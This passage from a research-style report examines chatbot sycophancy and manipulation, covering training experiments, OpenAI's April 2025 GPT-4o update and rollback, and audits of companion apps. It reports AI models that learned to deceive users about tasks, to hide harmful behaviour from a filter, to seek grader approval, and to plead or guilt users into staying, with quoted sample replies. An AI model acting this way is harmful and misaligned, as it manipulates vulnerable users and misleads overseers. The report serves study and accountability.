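Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but the harmful behaviour remained common even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training, which reduced some harmful behaviours but made others subtler. In the booking task, the model trained on the filtered data stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. Instead, it began raising doubts about the trip, which the filter was less likely to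 catch.

Standard tests also missed much of the damage. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores. Adding safety examples improved some scores without fixing the behaviour. A company's chatbot could pass a general sycophancy test and still exploit a small group of users.

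The main limitation is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such users but not how many real people resemble them. The researchers also call the setting about first-time harmful acts unrealistic. They did repeat the result with other models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct.

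Later work suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model seek its grader's approval more generally. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often followed the grader's preference. The study did not test flattery in a consumer product, but this tendency could lead a model to flatter whenever it expected the grader to reward flattery.

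The 2024 experiment helps show what companies could foresee, because it was published in November of that year, five months before OpenAI withdrew the ChatGPT update it had trained partly on users' ratings. By then, any company training on such ratings could have read the warning that average approval could rise while a minority of users came to harm.

### Reducing sycophancy and what it costs

Training does not have to leave a model sycophantic. Besides penalising agreement directly, developers can change the teacher models, the tone of the example answers or the placement of user profiles. Each change has a drawback, and some apparent improvements are misleading.

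Swapping the labels in OLMo 3's preference data nearly eliminated one form of sycophancy, but only by teaching the model to prefer the answers of a much weaker model. For most products, the loss in answer quality would outweigh the benefit. The researchers suggest choosing preferred and rejected answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy, which would keep the benefit of better answers. Deleting 60,000 suspicious pairs out of about 260,000 did not reduce the behaviour, and the researchers estimate that over 70% of the dataset could be removed without affecting it.

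Gupta and colleagues tried to correct fully trained models while they were answering. They found a direction in each model's internal activity associated with following a misleading cue, and subtracted it. This recovered 7% to 20% of the answers that the cue had made wrong, and preserved at least 90% of those the model had got right despite the cue.

Whether the correction produces a net gain depends on how many answers the cue spoils. If it spoils 30 of 100, the correction would restore between 2 and 6 of them and could lose up to 7 of the other 70. Gupta and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, and on these figures a company could not assume that it would improve a product overall.

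Making a model more confident has a different drawback, because it protects wrong answers from good suggestions as well as correct answers from bad ones. Conversely, De Marez and colleagues point out that training a model to admit uncertainty more accurately could make it easier to sway. A useful test of sycophancy therefore has to include cases where the user is right and check that the model accepts the correction.

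*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* found no checkpoint that handled disagreement well in every respect. A good model would keep a well-supported answer when the user merely objected, give more weight to credible sources, and change its answer more readily when it was unsure. Each of these behaviours appeared in at least one checkpoint, so they may be compatible, but nobody has yet identified which parts of training produce them.

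AI systems can now do some of this search. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, including sycophancy and deception. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This weakens any argument that a company lacks the staff to work on a known form of sycophancy. The approach helps less with behaviour that nobody has measured, such as the targeted manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

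Commercial obstacles may be harder to overcome. Training models to be cold kept them accurate, but the experiments on users suggest that people like a firmer chatbot less. Moving the user's profile away from the question reduced inappropriate agreement, but it might make the chatbot worse at using facts the user wanted it to remember.

### From small open models to commercial chatbots

Experiments on small open models can show that a cause is possible. If swapping labels in otherwise identical data changes the rate of surrender from 35% to 0.6%, then the choice of teacher can cause sycophancy. A commercial chatbot may still have acquired its sycophancy in another way, and its rate of surrender may be different.

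A model's size can even reverse the effect of post-training. De Marez and colleagues compared 23 base models with their post-trained versions under the most effective kind of pressure for each. The post-trained version was more resistant in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and when post-training made a small model less resistant, the drop was often large. This is a reason for caution about the rubric experiment, which used a single model with 3 billion parameters.

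Other findings hold up better in larger models. The study that separated push from gap repeated some of its tests on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Post-training still made the models more confident, and claims still pushed them by similar amounts. But all these tests used multiple-choice questions and short answers. They did not cover models that reason at length before answering, or the long personal conversations in which flattery may do the most harm.

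The evidence is more direct where outsiders can experiment on commercial models. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to be warmer and found that this made it less accurate. Most of the models in the profile study were also commercial. Anyone with access to a model can repeat such tests by adding a profile or changing the instructions.

Outsiders cannot do the same for the stages of a company's own training, because only the company has its base model, intermediate checkpoints and the ratings it trained on. The company could run the tests described here on each checkpoint and find out whether a habit came from pretraining, from example answers or from users' approval. If a company says its users caused the flattery, a regulator could reasonably ask for that comparison.

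## Company records: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a company training a chatbot to flatter is the ChatGPT update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI published two explanations within a week. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), in The New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), published later in The Wall Street Journal, describes how the company responded to competition. The source of each claim matters because OpenAI chose what to disclose, and some employees spoke anonymously while others had the company's approval.

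### How OpenAI built and tested the update

In April 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024 and updated several times since. For the April update, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes, aiming to improve science, coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. One version, which staff called HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

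OpenAI says the update combined changes to how the company used feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose a correction scores one point higher than an agreeing answer on the primary signal and one point lower on the thumbs signal. The weighted total favours the correction only if the primary signal has more than half the weight. A developer who gives the thumbs signal more than half will reward flattery, even without intending to. OpenAI's post does not give the real weights.

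OpenAI had also used its customers' approval in training before April. People involved in the work told Schechner and colleagues that the company had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT asked for millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but one that OpenAI entered anonymously on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) did far better than expected. The method also increased the number of daily users, which one person who worked on the model described as a "wow" bump.

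Engineers kept using these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe. If this account is right, the April update increased an existing dependence on users' approval, and removing the thumbs signal would have removed only part of the flattery.

The A/B test cannot show that flattery brought people back to HH, because HH differed from the previous version in several ways. Some users may have returned because it remembered more about them. However, OpenAI says that it often tests adjustments separately before combining them, and that each of these changes had looked beneficial on its own. The company may therefore have results for the thumbs signal alone, which would show how much that signal changed both the chatbot's answers and how often people came back.

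### The warning before the launch

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model and judge whether it behaved well, a step the company called a "vibe check". The published accounts differ on what these testers found.

According to OpenAI, some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in its tone and style. The company says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought that HH tried too hard to prolong conversations and affirmed users in exaggerated terms. Three employees said that the team created a channel on the company's Slack to discuss sycophancy.

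The two accounts may be compatible, since a complaint about over-the-top validation is about sycophancy even if the tester calls it a problem of tone. But the newspaper does not date the Slack channel or say whether the people who approved the launch had read it. Internal messages from before 24 April could settle this, and the lawsuits over GPT-4o may make some of them public.

OpenAI says it had to choose between good test results and its testers' subjective doubts, and that it launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It later called this decision "the wrong call".

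In March, users had also begun emailing chief executive Sam Altman and other company leaders about extraordinary conversations in which ChatGPT seemed to understand them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into the messages. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this "got it on our radar" as new behaviour. The emails were a sign that ChatGPT was affecting some people in unusual ways, but the users did not identify flattery as the cause.

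### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI released HH to all users on 24 and 25 April. Altman announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality", but users complained almost immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law lists more worrying reports, including one that ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

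By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an older version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Employees told the Times that when teams examined how they had made HH, they concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

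People liked HH in the trial and attacked it days later. Those who complained publicly may not have been typical users, and praise that earns a thumbs-up once can become annoying when it is constant. Good average ratings can also hide harm to a few people, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

The problem remained after the rollback. OpenAI restored a version from late March that staff called GG. This was apparently the update that Willison (2025) describes in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*. OpenAI had advertised that update as better at following instructions and solving technical problems, with improved intuition and fewer emojis. It reached second place on LM Arena.

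OpenAI told users they now had a version with "more balanced behavior". Yet Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of these updates. They add that OpenAI did not want to go further back, to a version before GG, because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

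OpenAI says in its GPT-5 system card that it also adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o model left in use, to reduce the remaining flattery. It adds that such prompts are easy to change but have less effect than further training. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

### Why OpenAI had no test for sycophancy

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for how its models should act, already included a rule that the assistant should be helpful and should not flatter users or always agree with them, as Fortune reported during the rollback. But the company did not check new models against this rule before releasing them.

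OpenAI offers some reasons. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, whereas flattery can harm users who have no bad intentions. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI also says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus.

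These reasons explain why the test was a low priority, but OpenAI could have built one sooner. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and that OpenAI was already working on its own when it launched HH. They do not report that anyone delayed the work to avoid learning the result.

OpenAI's staff had debated the related risk of emotional dependence as early as 2020, when the companion app Replika used the company's technology and some of its customers became dependent on their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky. She said some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Krueger was speaking about emotional dependence in general, so her remark is not evidence that anyone predicted how HH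 would behave.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to publish known limitations with each update.

### GPT-5 and the demand for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after training it to be less sycophantic. The company tested it on a fixed set of messages that might draw out flattery and scored the replies, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. It reports 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's standard version and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. The section on sycophancy does not define the scale, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. If the same grader also supplied the sycophancy reward used in training, GPT-5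 may have learned to score well with that grader, and the measured improvement could be larger than the real one.

Many users found GPT-5 cold and asked for GPT-4o back. Within days, Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Schechner and colleagues report that one user told him the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o were "a measure of success". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that the industry had judged new models by test scores and given too little attention to what people would lose when a familiar model disappeared.

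OpenAI also made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on the company's user forum, quotes the announcement, which promised small touches such as "Good question", "not flattery". The user who wrote the post was already complaining that "Great question!" had started to appear in replies. OpenAI said that internal tests found no rise in sycophancy, but the announcement gave no figures. Such tests mattered because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model for warmth can make it more likely to endorse false beliefs.

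From the autumn, OpenAI gave users more control over the chatbot's manner. They could choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and later adjust its warmth and enthusiasm. People who want a cheerful chatbot can therefore have one without everyone else getting it too. But OpenAI still chooses the default and trains each personality, and users who select "friendly" have not asked the chatbot to agree with their mistakes.

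On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to a new one and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It said it had since used their feedback to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

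Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, calculates that this share could amount to about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The number would be higher if ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, as the Times reported. The percentage may also understate the model's appeal, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers, so most people could not choose it.

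Supporters sent thousands of messages to a live podcast with Altman, and some tried to build their own versions of the model using the access that OpenAI still sold to developers. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* demanded a public apology and accused OpenAI of deceiving customers about how long the model would remain available and of silently moving conversations to "Safety Models". OpenAI went ahead and set 3 April as the date when business and education customers, the last with access in ChatGPT, would lose it.

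We can infer little about the company's motives from the retirement. A company that cared only about how much people used its products might have kept a model with such devoted users, but so few of them were left that OpenAI lost little by removing it.

### Daily users as a target

OpenAI has said that it does not want to maximise the time people spend with ChatGPT. In August 2025, it wrote that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked", and introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI expects good service to bring in revenue, because people whom ChatGPT helps will keep paying for it.

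Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, paid close attention to how often people used it. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track use by the hour, day, week and month. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was "controversial at the time". By April 2025, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure of success.

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, he warned of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

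OpenAI replied to the Times that it pays attention to return visits "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company builds ChatGPT to help people thrive and reach their goals. The defence is reasonable up to a point, since people do return to useful products and a target for daily users does not reward keeping anyone in a long conversation. But by the employees' account, HH also did better on daily returns, and OpenAI withdrew it because it flattered people. Return visits therefore cannot show that a new version is more useful unless the company also checks whether it is more sycophantic. OpenAI's study with MIT gave it another reason to consider more than how much people used ChatGPT, because it linked heavier use to worse outcomes, though it did not establish which caused which.

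In December, Altman declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI on LM Arena. His memo called for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should be at the top of such rankings, according to Schechner and colleagues. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, interprets the memo as a decision to pursue engagement even if it makes the models more sycophantic. The quoted passages do not state such a decision, but they do call for more of the kind of training that had contributed to the problem in April, and by December the company knew the risk.

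An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances users' feedback with expert review and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable". OpenAI also said it had changed its training to stop user feedback from having too much influence. Publishing a sycophancy score with every update would let outsiders check whether these safeguards work.

OpenAI still had commercial reasons to make ChatGPT more appealing. ChatGPT reached 910 million weekly users, but OpenAI had hoped for a billion by the end of 2025 (Palazzolo and Drew, *OpenAI's GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate*). In May 2026, the company made the default model more accurate and more personal, which could increase people's reliance on it (Axios, *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, 2026). Users were still complaining of "bland" answers that July (ThePrint, *Sam Altman takes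 responsibility for OpenAI struggles*, 2026).

### What companies have published since

OpenAI has expanded its testing beyond flattery. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, it describes an update launched on 3 October 2025, for which it consulted more than 170 mental health experts. The company says the work reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. It also added tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

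OpenAI has also developed a method, called deployment simulation, for estimating before release how a new model will behave. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. It then searches the new replies for problems and estimates how common each would be after release.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used the method to forecast how often the new model would break the company's content rules. It predicted, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy. When OpenAI tried the method on an existing model, the forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real rates.

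The same approach could work for sycophancy if the grader can recognise it. Comparing HH and GG on the same past conversations could have given OpenAI a measure of sycophancy to weigh against its good A/B results. But the simulation replaces only the last reply in each conversation, so it would miss how a flattering chatbot and its user can encourage each other over many turns.

Anthropic has published results from real conversations with its chatbot, Claude. In a 2026 study quoted by Willison, it found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described the two topics as exceptions among those it examined. This breakdown is useful because a low average could have hidden both problems. The figures cannot show whether Claude flatters more or less than ChatGPT, because the two companies used different conversations and measures.

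Researchers at Meta also studied flattery in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' work on preference data, but that study did not examine ratings from users of Meta's own chatbots. To compare the companies fairly, outsiders would need to run the same test on all their products and see how each company weighs user ratings and return visits when choosing which version to release.

### Which grade of responsibility fits

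OpenAI made several decisions about flattering models in 2025, and it knew more each time.

| Decision | What OpenAI knew | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| To launch HH in April | Staff had discussed sycophancy, and testers had doubts about the model's manner, but there was no test | Foreseeable but not tested for, by OpenAI's account; known and accepted, by the employees' account |
| To restore GG in April | Altman had said that recent updates were too sycophantic | Known and accepted |
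| To bring back GPT-4o in August | OpenAI's own test scored it nearly three times as high for sycophancy as GPT-5 | Known and accepted |

The grades do not measure how serious each decision was. Restoring GG reduced the immediate harm, because HH was worse. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in response to customers who had asked for it and could switch to GPT-5 at any time. But it gave HH to everyone by default, and the release notes did not warn users about the change in its behaviour.

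Both main accounts explain part of the launch. OpenAI used users' approval in training and as a reason to choose HH, as the user-preference account predicts. But OpenAI chose to add the thumbs signal, chose its weight, and trusted the A/B test over its own testers. These decisions support the company-design account's claim about control.

The evidence for the claim about motive is weaker. OpenAI wanted more people to return each day, and HH did well on that measure, but none of the published accounts describes an instruction or target that called for flattery. The company's rules discouraged it. OpenAI began withdrawing HH three days after launch and later trained GPT-5 to flatter less. The middle position, that a company can want growth and accept the risk of flattery, fits these facts best.

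New records could change this assessment. If managers knew before the launch that flattery was bringing people back to HH, and chose HH for that reason, the decision should be graded as intended. If the testers' concerns about validation never reached managers, OpenAI's account that it failed to test for a foreseeable problem would be more convincing.

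## Audits of companion apps and chatbot interfaces

ChatGPT's flattery broke OpenAI's published rules. By contrast, companion apps sell affection, so their makers have already decided that the chatbot should seem to care about the user. Outside researchers audit these apps by opening an account, following a script and recording what appears on the screen. They have found apps that plead with users, make them feel guilty or press them to pay. How strongly these findings support the company-design account depends largely on who wrote the apps' messages.

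### Who writes the words on the screen

Some of the text in an app is fixed, such as buttons, pop-ups and standard notifications. A designer writes it, and every user sees the same words until somebody changes them. Other text instructs the model, and users rarely see it in full. A system prompt may include an instruction to be affectionate, and a persona gives the model a character's name, history and temperament. The model then generates its replies, which can differ each time.

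| Layer | Example | How strongly it suggests deliberate design |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text and layout | A large "subscribe" button beside a small "X" | Strongly, because somebody chose the words and the layout |
| Instructions to the model | A persona that describes a jealous partner | Strongly if the company wrote it, less so if a user did |
| Generated replies | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | Weakly on its own, more strongly if the company knows about such replies and keeps them |

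In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the role of the interface from that of the replies. In November 2025 they walked through five popular companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) and noted 171 places where an app presented its character as human, for example by giving it feelings or having it suggest a walk. Of these, 67 came from the interface and 84 from generated text. In the other 20, the researchers could not tell how much each contributed.

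### Buttons, rewards and notifications

In the same walk-throughs, the researchers recorded 276 dark patterns, including some they were unsure about. A hundred of them concerned the choices that apps offered, and just over half of those made one option more prominent than another, usually through button design. Linky put its daily rewards on the subscription screen, so that people collecting a reward would also see the prices. Replika showed the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion reacted happily when the user bought things for it.

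Linky also sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive. To stop them, a user had to find at least four settings on two screens. Three of the apps gave the relationship a level, as in a video game, and Paradot awarded "relationship points" that counted towards the next level.

A company cannot blame a points system on the unpredictable behaviour of a language model. The company probably also wanted people to use the app more, because a reward for opening it every day has little other purpose. But many ordinary businesses run loyalty schemes, and a company can want customers to return without wanting to manipulate them. The researchers sometimes disagreed about where marketing became a dark pattern, for instance when an app rewarded people for inviting friends. Their definition also ignores the designer's intent, so their count does not measure how many of these features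 companies meant to be manipulative.

In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) sort the Center for Democracy and Technology's 37 patterns into five groups: exploiting users' data, misleading users, prolonging their use, simulating an emotional bond and pressing them to pay. They illustrate the patterns with published cases and a few tests of their own, but they had not seen every pattern in use. For example, they knew of no chatbot that had threatened to delete a user's memories unless the user paid.

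*Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) found 489 companion apps and examined 30. One of its clearest examples of manipulation is a screen in the app Cute AI that pleads with users to stay and chat, and not to "leave cruelly". Cute AI was one of ten apps picked at random from the most-reviewed tenth, after the top ten were set aside. If a designer wrote those words, it is hard to see what purpose they served except to keep people in the app. The designer may have meant them as a joke, but still chose to show them to people who were trying to leave.

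The evidence about ChatGPT's break reminder is more mixed. OpenAI presented the reminder as a sign that it was not trying to hold people's attention. In the version that Joshi and colleagues reproduce, "keep chatting" is a large black button, while the other option is small plain text that reads "This was helpful" and does not make clear that choosing it ends the session. A company intent only on longer conversations would have had no reason to add a reminder, but OpenAI could easily have made the two options equally prominent and labelled the second one "stop for now".

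Fixed features and conversation sometimes work together. Joshi and colleagues cite a complaint that Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that the user could not open, and that the chatbot then suggested "maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together". The company chose to blur the pictures and put them behind a paywall, whether or not it also wrote the reply. The simulated relationship made the sales pitch more personal.

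### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

The best evidence on generated replies concerns how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six widely used apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and saved the reply. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

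| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Rate | Carried adverts | Sold premium features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% | No | No |

The headline rate of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's closing discussion overstates this rate as "nearly half". Its abstract also refers to "real farewells", although no real users took part in the conversations.

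The manipulative replies fell into six types. The most common type, about a third of them, suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" A friend might say the same thing, and some readers would not call it manipulation. Without that category, at least 24.6% of the replies from the five commercial apps would still count as manipulative. About 8% of all replies from these apps implied that the user was neglecting the companion, 6% hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, and 5% described holding the user back, as in "\*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave\*".

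The two readers classified nearly every reply the same way, so other people could probably apply the categories consistently too. But both readers had helped write the paper and knew what findings were expected. The conversations were also very short, so they show that manipulation can begin within minutes of meeting a new companion, but not how often it happens to someone who has used the same companion for a year.

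In three sets of real conversations with Flourish and other chatbots, only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations included a farewell. The share rose in longer conversations and passed half in some of the longest, so these replies to farewells may mostly affect the heaviest users.

Rauh and colleagues similarly told each of their five apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete it. Nomi replied "Wait, please don't go!" and said that it would miss the user deeply. Linky replied "Why would you do that?", while HiWaifu's reply included a mild guilt trip but ended with the character walking away. These are single replies, so they don't show how often each app responds this way.

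### Whether the tactics keep people talking

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, choose a goodbye and receive either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones copied from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows results from both experiments.

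| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer. The paper's much-quoted claim that manipulation raised engagement "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages people sent after the hook, compared with almost none after a neutral reply. The hook kept people in the conversation for a little over 80 seconds longer. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

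The researchers told participants that their time was up and gave them a goodbye to send, so the participants had not really decided to leave. Some may also have thought that a good participant should answer the chatbot. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. About 43% answered politely, even when the chatbot had been coercive. One person it had tried to restrain offered to come back "after 8:00 pm".

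People who received the hook were more curious than those who received a neutral reply, but they did not expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation more, so enjoyment does not explain why they stayed. The other tactics made some people angry. Angry people sent more messages, often to correct the chatbot or tell it off, but did not stay noticeably longer.

This is a problem for the user-preference account, which treats people's behaviour as a sign of what they like. A company that trained a model to prolong conversations, or chose between versions by conversation length, could end up with manipulative goodbyes that its users never approved of. Williams and colleagues showed in simulated training how a model can learn such habits from feedback without being told to manipulate. A company relying on thumbs-up ratings might get a different result, because users could mark down a reply that annoyed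 them.

The hook would be especially easy to miss because, although it kept people talking the longest, it did not make them more likely to say they would quit, complain about the app or want to see the company sued. Physical restraint and emotional neglect made all three more likely. However, the neutral reply in that experiment was a rather cold "Okay. That's all for now", and the hook might have looked worse beside a friendly goodbye. The researchers also did not follow participants long enough to see whether they actually stopped using an app.

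### What differences between apps can show

De Freitas and colleagues take Flourish's result as evidence that a company's aims influence how its app behaves. Flourish gave no manipulative replies in 200, so its true rate under the same test is probably below 2%. This is good evidence that a company can offer an emotionally supportive chatbot without manipulating users who say goodbye, so the commercial apps could probably avoid it too.

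The audit is weaker evidence about motive. Flourish is a single app, and it differs from the others in purpose, customers and business model. Among the commercial apps, advertising does not predict the rate very well. PolyBuzz and Talkie carried adverts and had the highest rates, but Chai also carried adverts and had the lowest, well below Replika, which had none. This does not fit a simple theory that apps try to keep users from leaving because longer sessions sell more adverts.

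The audit also did not hold the underlying model constant. If two apps ran on the same model and one produced far more pleading messages, the difference would have to come from something in the product, such as the system prompt, the persona or further training. If they ran on different models, one developer may have bought or built a model more prone to melodrama. Training data includes a great deal of fiction, in which lovers often beg each other to stay, so a company might get this behaviour just by asking for a romantic character.

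De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the cause is unknown. They list training, developers' prompts and unexpected effects of fine-tuning as possible causes, and say that researchers still need to find out whether designers know how common the behaviour is. Joshi and colleagues also accept that a chatbot can produce a dark pattern that nobody intended, but argue that differences between platforms show that design choices often create the conditions for it.

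Tests of the models could help separate these causes. *DarkBench* (2025), by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, is a benchmark for detecting dark patterns in text from prominent language models. An auditor could send the same goodbyes to a companion app and, where possible, directly to the model behind it. If only the app pleaded with the user to stay, the model's ordinary training would probably not be the cause. The result would still depend on which replies the auditor counted as manipulative. Kran and colleagues warn that their own choice of patterns and prompts may reflect their assumptions, and that somebody could use the benchmark to train a more manipulative model.

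### Characters that users write, and users who want them

On many apps, users create the personas. Of the 29 apps that Brigham and colleagues could classify, 16 let users create characters and share them with everyone else. To test PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, De Freitas and colleagues chose at random from the popular characters that the apps displayed. Some of those characters may have pleaded because a user had written them as needy or possessive, in which case the rates for these three apps would partly reflect what their users create and choose.

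*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and about 25, and on excerpts from most of their chats. One woman chose a Character.AI character that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a novel. She had not read the book, and the character seemed to be a gentleman. It later insulted her and told her what to wear, and when she tried to end the relationship, it threatened suicide. The experience left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

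The threat fits the character, so it is poor evidence that Character.AI wanted its chatbots to threaten suicide. But the company offered a stranger's character to a user who did not know what it contained, and its system did not block the threat. The company could have shown her a clear description of the character or blocked suicide threats made in response to a break-up, regardless of who wrote the persona.

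Companies also influence which characters users write. Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot show how much people use each character and reward the creators of popular ones with in-app currency, according to Rauh and colleagues. If possessive characters hold people's attention, these rewards will lead creators to write more of them, even if no employee asks for them. Linky also offers a category called "Yandere", a term from Japanese fiction for a character whose love is obsessive and often violent. The category is stronger evidence of the company's choices than any single jealous reply, because the company decided to offer possessiveness as a type of product.

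Some customers want that, and many more want a companion that says it will miss them. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants chose an app because it could make explicit pictures. Another thought his companion was worth the \$40 he paid because it appeared to share his experience of being autistic. For people like them, a sad goodbye may be part of a story they chose to take part in, and removing it would make the product worse.

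Other users did not get what they had asked for. One woman told her companion that she disliked how it turned every subject to sex, but it kept doing so even after they argued about it. While another woman was visiting her real boyfriend, her chatbot sent her notifications asking where she was and why she was with somebody else. The jealous tone may have come from the model or the persona, but the company had decided to let the app contact people when they were not using it.

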